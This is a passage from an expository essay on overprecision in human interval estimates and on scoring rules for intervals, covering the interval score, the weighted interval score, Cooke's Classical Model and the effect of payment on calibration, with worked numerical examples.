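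The same formula works for intervals. Someone estimating the population of the United Kingdom in bands of 10 million, up to 100 million, might assign a probability of 7 percent to 40–50 million, 18 percent to 50–60 million, 40 percent to 60–70 million, 22 percent to 70–80 million, 10 percent to 80–90 million and 3 percent to 90–100 million. Their best guess depends on J as follows.

| J | Best guess (millions) | Probability that it is true |
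|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 to 90 | 90 percent |
| 6 | 50 to 80 | 80 percent |
| 20 | 60 to 80 | 62 percent |
| 100 | 60 to 70 | 40 percent |

With J at 6, barely enough to make "Joe" a good guess, a calibrated person already falls 10 points short of 90 percent. To produce hit rates like those in most studies, people would have to value informativeness much more, at least with these beliefs. Dorst and Mandelkern note that J can reasonably be very high. If Joe had a 50 percent chance, Don had 10 percent and 40 other candidates had 1 percent each, nearly everyone would guess Joe, but in the model that is the best guess only if J is above 2,000.

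Dorst and Mandelkern use the theory to explain three findings:

- People give intervals of similar width whatever percentage the researcher requests. They hear an ordinary request for a guess, and the unfamiliar number makes little difference to it.
- People doubt their own intervals. In one study, participants gave ten 90 percent intervals and then estimated, on average, that six contained the truth. "Nine out of ten" rules out no more possibilities than "six out of ten", so they have no reason to shade the second answer.
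- Intervals from the range format contain the truth less often than intervals from the two-point format. Narrowing a range rules out more values. But if the question asks for one number that is almost certainly too low, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million".

The third explanation is the most impressive, because naive sampling explains the same difference only with an extra assumption. But if people's beliefs were calibrated and they narrowed their answers only when asked for a range, the two-point format should produce calibrated intervals. In Soll and Klayman's first experiment, the two-point format's hit rate was still 23 points too low, so that shortfall must have another cause.

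The theory also fits the finding that people are much better at judging a given interval than at producing one, because someone judging an interval doesn't choose its width. However, sampling theories, such as the one in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same finding without assuming that people want to be informative.

### Overprecision when nobody asks for a range

If people were overprecise only because they wanted to give useful ranges, they should not be overprecise when nobody asks for a range. Albert Mannes and Don Moore tested this in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes the design. Participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly selected days and could win lottery tickets. In some trials, any estimate close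 to the actual temperature won tickets. In others, tickets went only to correct guesses and overestimates, or only to correct guesses and underestimates.

People shifted their estimates too little in the safe direction. They corrected this only when the researchers told them that their errors were 2.5 times as large as they really were. The participants were giving a single number to win a ticket and had no listener to inform, so they do seem to have been too sure of themselves.

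*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020) supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed 446 people photographs of five strangers and asked them to guess each stranger's weight, then to estimate the chance that the guess was within 10 pounds. The researchers had fixed the range, so people couldn't narrow it to seem more informative. On average, people put the chance at 66 percent, but their guesses were within 10 pounds only 36 percent of the time.

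Dorst and Mandelkern could reply that guessing weights is hard, and that people often underestimate their accuracy on easy tasks. This pattern appears in many tests where people rate their confidence in an answer, which is why Dorst and Mandelkern consider the evidence for general overconfidence mixed. But people are still overprecise in these two cases.

Another result from Moore and Schatz is more favourable to them. In a second study, 115 people gave 50 percent intervals for weights and for the numbers on bingo balls, and also rated how confident they felt. When an interval missed, people who had felt more confident were more surprised, but the width of the interval predicted almost none of their surprise. You would expect this if width is a poor measure of how sure a person is, although Moore and Schatz also consider that two opposite effects may have cancelled out.

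Experts' overly narrow intervals are hard to excuse as attempts to be informative. The marketing staff's narrow sales range led to the badly planned factory and didn't help their company, which needed to know how low sales might fall. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), cited by Teigen and colleagues, found that only 36 percent of actual values fell inside managers' 80 percent intervals.

Such experts may still have given narrow ranges to appear knowledgeable, which is a different motive from helping the listener. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that listeners take narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge, but not in every context. People trusted ranges more than single figures in weather forecasts and climate projections. A wide range for the price of a flight can also suggest that the speaker knows how much fares vary, whereas a wide range for the length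 of the flight path suggests ignorance.

### Reasonable, or only understandable?

The researchers in these studies asked for intervals that would contain the truth a stated percentage of the time, not for guesses. Yaniv and Foster also told their 95 percent group how many errors that level allowed. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people who answer with a guess have misunderstood the question, but they defend the habit behind the misunderstanding, since someone who gave true 90 percent intervals in daily life would have to say they will answer an email in "between 1 day and 3 months".

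A reader who commented on their essay proposed a stricter test. People behave irrationally if they are able to do a task well, would do better by their own values if they did, and still fail to. The first condition holds at least in part, because the same people do better when the question comes in another form. The second is doubtful in most quizzes, where participants gain nothing from a well-calibrated interval. (Whether a researcher can reward honest intervals at all is a question for the next section.)

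Dorst answers that even a mistake in the laboratory could come from a useful habit. He compares such a mistake to errors in the Stroop task, in which people must name the colour of the ink but can't help reading the word. Someone who says "red" when the word "red" appears in black ink has made an error, but being able to read without trying is useful.

The comparison makes narrowing an interval understandable, but not reasonable for someone who has time to think and whose client has asked for a range that will contain the truth nine times in ten. An engineer who sizes a flood barrier from a hydrologist's "90 percent" range will build it too low if the range was a guess. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), whom Yaniv and Foster discuss, found that favouring the more informative answer can even work against the speaker. Their participants often predicted that a person described to them belonged to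 the physics department when they could have said "natural sciences", which was bound to be right at least as often. In one study, the broader answer also had a higher expected payoff.

Dorst's *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020) gives a separate defence that doesn't involve listeners, arguing that even perfectly rational people can be expected to give intervals that are too tight on many tests. But an engineer who uses such an interval to set the height of a barrier would still build it too low.

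### How people judge a range once they know the outcome

A forecaster who narrows a range to please listeners may disappoint them later. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle studied this in five experiments on floods and volcanic eruptions. In the first, one geologist predicted that a lava flow would reach 25 to 35 kilometres, and another predicted 5 to 55. Before hearing the outcome, 88 percent of the 250 participants thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87 percent thought that geologist had more advanced models.

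The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 kilometres, depending on the version a participant read. All three distances were outside the narrow range, and participants now rated the forecast of the geologist who gave the wide range as more correct. They did not rate a flow of 55 kilometres, at the edge of the wide range, as less well predicted than one of 45.

People judged this way even when the forecaster did not claim that the narrow range would contain the outcome. In the second experiment, one geologist gave a 50 percent chance that floodwater would reach 4 to 7 kilometres, and the other gave a 90 percent chance of 2 to 9. Both forecasts could come from the same beliefs. The water reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 kilometres, always outside the narrow range but within the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants rated the 90 percent forecast 6.1 on average and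 the 50 percent forecast 3.2. They treated the miss as an error, although a 50 percent interval should miss half the time.

In the third experiment, people rated a wide forecast that contained the outcome as more correct than a narrow one that missed it, even though the narrow one had the closer best guess. Some participants read a forecast that a flood would reach 2 to 8 kilometres, with 5 as the most likely value, and others read a forecast of 5 to 7, with 6 as the most likely. The flood reached 8 kilometres.

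These ratings don't follow normalised error. In the fourth experiment, a hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 centimetres. Rises of 40, 50, 60 and 70 centimetres correspond to normalised errors of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which increase in equal steps. Participants rated the forecast about equally correct for the first three rises and much less correct for the fourth. Their trust in the hydrologist followed the same pattern.

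This seems to contradict the United Nations result, where people knew the truth and still chose the narrow interval that missed it. Teigen and colleagues point out that Yaniv and Foster asked people which estimate they preferred, whereas their own participants rated how correct each forecast was. The estimates people rejected in Yaniv and Foster's work were also extremely wide, and the ones they preferred missed the truth by only a little. So someone can reasonably call "50 to 300" correct and still prefer "140 to 150".

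The wording of a bound matters too. In the fifth experiment, participants read the same range of 20 to 60 centimetres and completed a statement about how much the water "can" rise, and most chose 60. They still thought the statement fairly accurate when the water rose by 70, although the same rise had counted heavily against the forecast of "20 to 60 centimetres".

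## How can wide and narrow intervals be scored fairly?

To rank or pay judges, a researcher needs a rule that combines hits and widths in one number. The simplest rules fail because judges can exploit them. Paying for hits alone rewards endlessly wide intervals. If the target is exactly 80 percent, a judge can meet it over ten questions by giving eight intervals wide enough to be certain hits and deliberately giving two that miss. A judge can also shrink the normalised error, which is the error divided by the width, by widening the interval.

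Adding a fixed penalty for each miss to the width and asking judges to keep the total low seems more sensible, but the less a judge knows, the more this rule encourages a narrow answer. Suppose a judge's belief about a distance is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. With a penalty of 5.7 kilometres per miss, the judge expects the lowest total from an interval they believe has an 80 percent chance of containing the distance. If the standard deviation is 2 kilometres, the best interval has only a 39 percent chance, by the judge's own belief. Above about 2.3 kilometres, the best answer is a single point, which is practically certain to miss. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call this Casella's paradox.

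### The interval score

The interval score avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the distance by which the interval misses. If L and U are the bounds and α is the probability of a miss, the score is

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the nearest bound.

The second term applies only when the interval misses. Its multiplier is 10 for 80 percent intervals (α = 0.2), 20 for 90 percent and 40 for 95 percent. Lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) traces the idea to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

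The Nile is about 6,650 kilometres long. An 80 percent interval of 5,000 to 7,500 contains the true length and scores 2,500. An interval of 6,800 to 7,300 misses by 150 kilometres and scores 500 + 10 × 150 = 2,000, which is better because lower scores are better. An interval of 7,000 to 7,500 misses by 350 kilometres and scores 4,000. So a narrow interval that just misses can score better than a wide one that hits, but this advantage disappears quickly as the miss grows.

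The multiplier is chosen so that honest answers do best. Suppose a judge considers raising the upper bound by one kilometre. The interval becomes a kilometre wider, which adds 1 to the score whatever happens. But if the river is longer than the upper bound, the interval now misses by a kilometre less, which takes 2/α off the score. On average, the score changes by

1 − (2/α) × (probability that the true value is above U).

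An upper bound gives the best expected score when the judge thinks the probability of the truth lying above it is α/2, or 10 percent for an 80 percent interval. If the judge thinks the probability is higher, raising the bound improves the expected score, and if it is lower, reducing the bound does. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the expected score is lowest when each tail holds α/2. This is true whatever the shape of the judge's probability distribution.

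The table shows the expected 80 percent score for someone whose belief is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.

| Bounds | Probability inside | Width | Average penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.6 | 45 percent | 1.20 | 3.37 | 4.57 |
| ±1.0 | 68 percent | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| ±1.28 | 80 percent | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| ±1.6 | 89 percent | 3.20 | 0.46 | 3.66 |
| ±2.5 | 99 percent | 5.00 | 0.04 | 5.04 |

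The interval of ±0.6 is 0.47 times as wide as the honest one, the same ratio Soll and Klayman found for the range format. Overprecision of that size therefore makes the expected score about 30 percent worse. A smaller error, such as giving a 68 or an 89 percent interval instead of an 80 percent one, makes it only about 4 percent worse, so the score gives people little reason to fine-tune their bounds.

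### Two judges, five dates

Suppose Nadia and Tom each give 80 percent intervals for the years of five events.

| Event | True year | Nadia's interval | Nadia's score | Tom's interval | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of Newton's *Principia* | 1687 | 1680 to 1690 | 10 | 1650 to 1720 | 70 |
| Opening of the Suez Canal | 1869 | 1875 to 1885 | 70 | 1850 to 1890 | 40 |
| First modern Olympic Games | 1896 | 1895 to 1900 | 5 | 1880 to 1910 | 30 |
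| Opening of the Panama Canal | 1914 | 1900 to 1910 | 50 | 1900 to 1930 | 30 |
| First ascent of Everest | 1953 | 1950 to 1955 | 5 | 1920 to 1950 | 60 |
| Average | | | 28 | | 46 |

Nadia has a better score than Tom, even though her hit rate is only 60 percent and his is exactly 80 percent. Her intervals are on average a fifth as wide as his, and her two misses are small. Someone who wants to know roughly when these things happened would get more useful answers from Nadia.

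If all five of Nadia's intervals had been twice as wide around the same midpoints, four would have been hits and her average score would have improved from 28 to 18. So an overprecise judge who knows a lot can score better than a calibrated judge who knows less, and still have a reason to widen her intervals.

### Which intervals can a score reward?

The interval score rewards equal-tailed intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting asked whether any score could do the same for other kinds. They call a kind of interval elicitable if some scoring rule gives people their best expected score only when they report that interval.

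The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because its bounds are two quantiles, and proper scores for quantiles exist. Many scoring rules would work. But the interval score is essentially the only one, up to a constant multiple, that also treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the bounds and the true value all shift by the same amount.

"Any interval you are 80 percent sure of" is not elicitable. Suppose someone is waiting for a parcel and doesn't know which of two couriers has it. The range "2 to 6 days" has an 80 percent chance of being right with either courier, while "1 to 5 days" has a 90 percent chance with the first and a 70 percent chance with the second.

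If the person knew which courier had the parcel, only "2 to 6" would be an 80 percent interval, so a proper rule would have to give it the better expected score in both cases. If the couriers are equally likely, each range's expected score is the average over the two cases, so "2 to 6" still scores better. But "1 to 5" now also has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the rule still gives it a worse expected score. No scoring rule can avoid this contradiction. Asking for *at least* 80 percent doesn't help, because Brehmer and Gneiting cite a proof that this isn't elicitable either.

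The shortest 80 percent interval fails for a different reason, which is that a tiny change in the probabilities can double its length. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a plumber will arrive within the next hour, with every moment equally likely, and a 20 percent chance of arrival two to five hours from now. The shortest 80 percent interval is 0 to 1 hour. Now add a tiny chance that the plumber is following another schedule, in which the 80 percent is spread evenly over the first two hours. The first hour now holds slightly less than 80 percent, so the shortest 80 percent interval becomes 0 to 2 hours.

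Expected scores don't jump like this. A rule that favours "0 to 1" under the first schedule will still favour it when the second schedule has a small enough chance, even though "0 to 1" is no longer the right answer. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the shortest interval isn't elicitable for several broad classes of belief that matter in practice, including beliefs about counts. They leave the question open for beliefs that give some probability to every possible value, such as mixtures of bell curves.

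These results affect how researchers should word their questions. The usual instruction is to give a range that you are 80 percent sure contains the true value, but no scoring rule can properly reward people for following it. The interval score can even penalise people who do. For the traveller waiting for a taxi, the shortest 80 percent interval (0 to 16.1 minutes) has an expected score of 36.1, which is worse than the 32.5 for the equal-tailed interval (1.1 to 23.0 minutes).

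Researchers who plan to use the interval score should therefore ask for the 10 and 90 percent quantiles, as in the two-point format. If they want different tail probabilities, they can set the multiplier for each bound to 1 divided by the probability that should lie beyond it. For example, an engineer who wants a 5 percent chance that the true value falls below the interval and a 15 percent chance that it falls above would use 20 for misses below and about 6.7 for misses above.

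Intervals can therefore be scored fairly if the researcher tells forecasters which quantiles to report. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that full probability distributions can be compared with proper scores "whereas interval forecasts cannot", and suggest giving up intervals altogether. But they assume throughout that nobody has given the forecasters this instruction. In one of their examples, a correct 75 percent interval with a width of 0.13 gets a score of 0.29, while an interval with a width of 0.19 that holds only 70 percent gets a better score, 0.26. This happens because the first interval is the shortest one and the second is close to the equal-tailed one, which the score was designed to reward.

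Some ambiguity remains when the answer is a whole number. In the earlier example with counts from 0 to 3, four ranges were valid equal-tailed 80 percent intervals. All four have an expected score of 3, so the score gives people no incentive to choose the shortest.

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) assumes that no consistent score exists for classical confidence intervals, although one does for prediction intervals.

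### Units and logarithms

The interval score is in the units of the question, so a score of 2,500 for the Nile in kilometres becomes 2.5 million in metres. If a researcher averages it with Nadia's scores for the five dates, the Nile score will dominate the average. Even when all the questions use the same unit, those with large answers can dominate, as with the populations of countries.

A common solution is to take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring. With base 10, the score becomes

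log₁₀(U/L) + (2/α) × log₁₀(factor by which the interval misses).

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a range from 1 million to 10 million people has a width of 1, and so does a range from 1 to 10 kilometres. If someone gives an 80 percent interval of 1 million to 2 million for a city of 2.5 million, the upper bound is too low by a factor of 1.25, and the score is 0.30 + 10 × 0.097 = 1.27. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of forecasting by language models, uses this version to stop questions with large numbers from dominating the average.

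Taking logarithms keeps the score proper because the 10 percent quantile of a logarithm is the logarithm of the 10 percent quantile. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) includes a short proof. Shortest intervals don't always carry over in this way, which is another reason to prefer equal-tailed ones. If 1 to 3 is the shortest 80 percent interval for a length, 1 to 9 isn't necessarily the shortest for the square of that length.

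The choice of scale can still change which judge scores better. Suppose one judge says the Nile is between 3,000 and 6,000 kilometres long, and another says between 7,300 and 10,300. Both intervals are 3,000 kilometres wide and miss by 650, so both score 9,500 on the ordinary scale. On the logarithmic scale, the low interval scores 0.75 and the high one 0.55, because the same distance in kilometres is a larger ratio at lower values. Both scores are proper, so the researcher should choose between them before seeing the answers.

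Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the ordinary score suits questions whose answers are on a similar scale, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The logarithmic score suits quantities of very different sizes, such as the number of trees in the United States, where the main task is to get the order of magnitude right. The logarithmic score doesn't work if the answer could be zero or negative.

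Another option is to divide each question's score by a number fixed in advance, such as the typical error in a pilot study. Dividing by the true value would make the score improper. The penalty for a miss would be smaller when the true value is large, so judges would do better by shifting their bounds down.

### Several levels at once

A single 80 percent interval reveals nothing about where inside it a person thinks the true value is. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score, which combines a median with intervals at several levels. If m is the median, y is the true value and there are K intervals, the score is

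[½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score at level α] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals. The weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α, so a miss costs its distance at every level, while the cost of width depends on the level.

Suppose someone gives a median of 6,000 kilometres for the length of the Nile, a 50 percent interval of 5,500 to 6,800 and an 80 percent interval of 5,000 to 7,500. The true length is 6,650, so both intervals contain it. The median contributes ½ × 650 = 325, the 50 percent interval 0.25 × 1,300 = 325 and the 80 percent interval 0.1 × 2,500 = 250. Dividing the total of 900 by 2.5 gives a score of 360 kilometres. If someone gives only a median, the score is its distance from the truth, here 650 kilometres, so researchers can compare people who give intervals with people who give a single number.

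The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths in the United States, used the median and 11 intervals with coverage from 10 to 98 percent, or 23 quantiles in total. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels and also reports the 80 percent interval score separately. Few people would be willing to state 23 quantiles for each question in a questionnaire, but a median and two intervals are manageable.

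Unlike some other proper scores, the interval score and its weighted version give credit for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a number that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, because its probability is more spread out. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 88 against 104 (lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to 190. This makes sense if the number is the hospital beds needed on a given day, because a hospital that prepared for the 95 percent quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

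The average of proper scores is also proper, but a few hard questions can dominate it. For example, Bracher and colleagues note that forecasts far into the future tend to have more variable scores, and suggest also averaging the scores separately for each forecast horizon.

### Points for learners

Greenberg needed a score for an online training program in which people answer many questions and see their points after each one. The interval score has several drawbacks for this purpose. One terrible answer can outweigh hours of good ones. A hit in the middle of the interval earns no more than a hit at the edge. People who know nothing and say so with an enormous interval get an enormous penalty, though they would expect zero.

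Greenberg therefore designed two rules in which higher is better. The Distance rule gives at most 10 points for a hit. If x is the true value and c is a scale, which Greenberg set at 100, the points for a hit are

10 × [4 × (x − L) × (U − x) / (U − L)²] × 1/(1 + (U − L)/c).

The part in square brackets is 1 when the true value is at the midpoint of the interval and falls to 0 at the bounds. The last factor reduces the points for wide intervals. For misses, the rule subtracts points in much the same way as the interval score, but never more than about 57. It also widens each interval slightly before scoring, so that an interval earns some points when the true value is exactly on a bound. The Order of Magnitude rule does the same with logarithms.

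Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper, and the effect can be large. Someone whose belief about a date is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 years would average about 4.6 points under the Distance rule by giving an honest 80 percent interval. Doubling the interval's width would make it almost certain to contain the date and raise the average to about 5.6. Much of the reward is for having the truth near the middle of the interval, which is easier when the interval is wider.

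Since most people start with intervals that are too narrow, a push toward wider ones may do beginners no harm. But someone who gets good at earning points will end up underconfident. To make higher scores mean better performance, a program could subtract the interval score from a fixed number of points, which keeps it proper, and show learners their hit rate separately. The program would have to allow occasional very large losses, because a cap would remove the reason to avoid extreme errors.

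### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed a widely used method for consulting experts, argues that proper scores reward the wrong thing, because rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives the example of an expert who assigns heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the usual rules, this expert gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the forecast.

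The interval score has a similar limitation because it ignores the direction of a miss. If four of a judge's 20 intervals miss, the score is the same whether all four true values fell above the intervals or two fell above and two below, as long as the distances are the same. Only a check on the whole set of answers would reveal a tendency to guess too low.

Nane and Cooke also compare two imaginary weather forecasters, each making 1,000 forecasts. For the first, it rains on exactly 5 percent of the days given a 5 percent chance of rain, 15 percent of the days given a 15 percent chance, and so on. The second uses the same percentages equally often, but it rains on only 1 percent of the days given less than a 50 percent chance and on 99 percent of the days given more. The second is badly calibrated but gets a much better Brier score, a standard proper score for such forecasts (0.18, against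 0.34 for the first, where lower is better). As with Nadia and Tom, the better choice depends on how the forecasts will be used. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rightly choose the second forecaster, but someone who needs to take the stated percentages literally could reasonably complain about that forecaster.

Their example about intervals is weaker because it compares scores for different stated coverages, and scores tend to be lower at lower coverage. In the example, a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90 percent interval, 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who absurdly claims that the single point 0.5 has a 40 percent chance of being exactly right gets a better score, 0.83. The table compares the two answers at the same coverage.

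| Stated coverage | Honest interval | Its expected score | Expected score of the single point 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.00 |
| 80 percent | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 40 percent | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The honest interval scores best in every row. In an earlier note, *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, Cooke (2022) accepts that the example no longer works if everyone must give 90 percent intervals. The example is still a useful warning for researchers who let people choose their own percentage, as in the four-step procedure. Unless researchers convert the intervals to a common level before scoring them, people can improve their scores just by claiming less confidence.

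### Testing the whole set

Cooke's alternative, the Classical Model, tests calibration over a set of questions and rewards information separately. Experts give their 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for about ten quantities in their field whose true values the researcher knows or will soon learn. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values if the expert is calibrated.

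The researcher compares these percentages, p, with the shares actually observed, s, by calculating

2n × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where n is the number of questions and the sum runs over the four ranges. For a calibrated expert, this number follows a known distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom), at least approximately. The expert's accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this far from the expected percentages.

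Suppose that, out of ten true values, none falls below an expert's 5 percent quantile, five fall between the 5 and 50 percent quantiles, four fall between the 50 and 95 percent quantiles, and one falls above the 95 percent quantile. The formula gives 1.5 and an accuracy of 0.68. For another expert, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so only four of the ten 90 percent intervals contain the true value. The formula gives 15 and an accuracy of about 0.002.

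The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over a range that includes every expert's answers and the true value. The score doesn't depend on the units of measurement. An expert's weight is accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. Because accuracy can vary by a factor of hundreds and information varies far less, information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate. Very narrow intervals like Nadia's therefore can't make up for bad calibration.

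The method answers the objection about 100 heads, but it has other weaknesses. With ten questions, the test can detect only large differences, and the chi-squared approximation is poor, as Nane and Cooke acknowledge. The test also assumes that the answers are independent. Because it uses only totals, an expert could do well with some mix of certain hits and deliberate misses, and only the information score would count against this. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The researcher also has to choose a test, and *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) found that five measures of accuracy behaved differently when applied to 6,864 expert estimates.

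Supporters of proper scoring can separate calibration from knowledge without giving up the interval score. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, show that the average score can be split into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by always giving the same interval, based on how the true values vary overall. Discrimination is how much the judge's knowledge could improve that score, and miscalibration is how much of that improvement the judge loses by setting the bounds badly.

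Suppose the true values in a set of questions have a standard deviation of 2, and a judge knows enough to reduce this to 1 but gives intervals of only ±0.6. The average score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration, which is 7.02 − 3.51 + 1.06 = 4.57. The miscalibration term measures the fault that Cooke wants to expose, and the discrimination term shows that the judge still knows a great deal. Estimating these terms from real answers takes many more intervals than a short quiz provides.

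A proper score is better for paying people and choosing between judges, because judges can't game it by hedging across questions. A test of the whole set is better for deciding whether to take a judge's percentages literally.

### Report all three numbers

Researchers often report the hit rate and average width without the score, but these two numbers can mislead even together. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series of values in which some steps were much harder to predict than others. They compared three methods of making 95 percent intervals, using 100,000 intervals for each. The table gives each method's score, where lower is better.

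| Method | Hit rate | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interval for each step | 95.0 percent | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.1 percent | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Interval with the smallest average width | 95.0 percent | 3.79 | 5.2 |

The last method is the best by hit rate and width, and only the score reveals its problem. On the hardest steps, it shrinks the interval to a single point, then offsets the resulting misses by missing less often on other steps. Allen and colleagues likewise warn that an overall hit rate can be correct because errors in different situations cancel out.

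The score alone isn't enough either, because Nadia's 28 and Tom's 46 don't show that Nadia's intervals are too narrow. Researchers should report the hit rate, the average width and the interval score together. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in AI systems, reports hit rates beside its interval scores. Counting separately how often the truth falls above and below the interval would also show whether a judge's intervals are consistently too low.

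Judges should also answer the same questions, because a judge who gets easier ones can look better than the others. In one study that Nane and Cooke analysed, 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 questions. Differences between the questions explained 55 percent of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained only 2 percent.

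Twenty questions are too few to separate judges whose expected scores are close. Suppose one judge gives honest 80 percent intervals and another, who knows just as much, gives intervals about half as wide. Their expected scores are 3.51 and 4.57, but if their errors are independent, the judge with the narrower intervals will score better on a 20-question quiz roughly one time in five.

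## Do payment, feedback and training improve calibration?

An overprecise judge can reach the right hit rate by widening every interval, but learning which questions need wider intervals is harder and more useful.

Suppose a judge dates historical events and gives 80 percent intervals. Half the events are familiar to the judge, whose guesses miss by a standard deviation of 10 years. The other half are unfamiliar, and the standard deviation is 40 years. If the errors are bell-shaped, training could change the judge's intervals in these two ways:

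| Judge | Width, familiar events | Width, unfamiliar events | Hit rate | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 years | 20 years | 44 percent | 143 |
| Has learned to add width | 68 years | 68 years | 80 percent | 112 |
| Has learned what they don't know | 26 years | 103 years | 80 percent | 88 |

Both kinds of training bring the overall hit rate exactly to the target, with nearly equal average interval widths. But the intervals of the judge who only adds width contain almost every familiar date and only 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

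### Paying for better bounds

People in most interval studies earn nothing extra for good bounds, so they may not think very hard. Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, offered a reward based on penalties that, like the interval score, are smallest on average when the bounds are the right quantiles. The paid participants gave wider intervals than a control group and had a higher hit rate. Money had a stronger effect than feedback and an explicit warning.

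Krawczyk concludes that intervals are too narrow partly because people make too little mental effort. That is plausible, but someone who was just being cautious because money was at stake would also give wider intervals, which would contain the truth more often. Midpoints closer to the truth, or widths that better matched the size of the errors, would be better evidence of effort.

*Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence* (Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson, 2003) reports a larger effect. Measured overconfidence fell by about 65 percent when participants were offered money and asked frequency questions, such as how many of their ten intervals contained the truth. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the questions. The study also paid participants for correctly judging, afterwards, how well they and the average participant had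 done, not for giving good intervals.

Measured overconfidence can therefore fall without any interval changing, because the hit rate is now compared with the person's own prediction instead of the stated coverage. Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, paid for the same kind of prediction. In their control group of 34 people, an average of 4.8 of ten 90 percent intervals contained the truth, 4.2 short of the required nine. People predicted 8.0 hits, so the shortfall from their own prediction was 3.2, about a quarter smaller. For 50 percent intervals, comparing hits with predictions instead increased measured overconfidence, since people predicted 5.6 hits and got 3.3.

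The 65 percent reduction is therefore far from a general rule. This kind of payment is also easy to exploit, because a participant who gives ten absurdly wide intervals and predicts ten hits will be right about their own score. Cesarini and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the response format and to a strong aversion to wide intervals, which they consider a socially rational wish to be informative.

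### Paid answers may not be honest ones

A proper score rewards honesty only if people care solely about their average earnings. If a researcher pays a fixed sum minus the interval score, raising the upper bound of an 80 percent interval increases the payment only when the truth lies above that bound. A risk-averse person values extra money most after a large loss, so they will raise the bound beyond their 90 percent quantile and look less overprecise than they are.

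Bets can also mismeasure confidence. A cautious person might accept 50 cents for a ticket with a 60 percent chance of paying a dollar, and a researcher who infers a probability from that price will get 50 percent. *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?* (Murad, Sefton and Starmer, 2014) compared unpaid ratings of people's own performance with the prices they put on bets about it. The unpaid ratings showed overconfidence or underconfidence depending on the difficulty of the task, while the bets showed general underconfidence.

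Researchers have tried to improve the payment rules. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam, in which a proper score rescaled to allow for people's dislike of losses produced more truthful probabilities. Another method turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that this method led to systematically distorted reports, according to the registration of *Replication* (2025), a repeat of their experiment. Both methods score probabilities, but an interval score is at least as hard to explain, and participants who don't understand the formula can't respond to it as intended.

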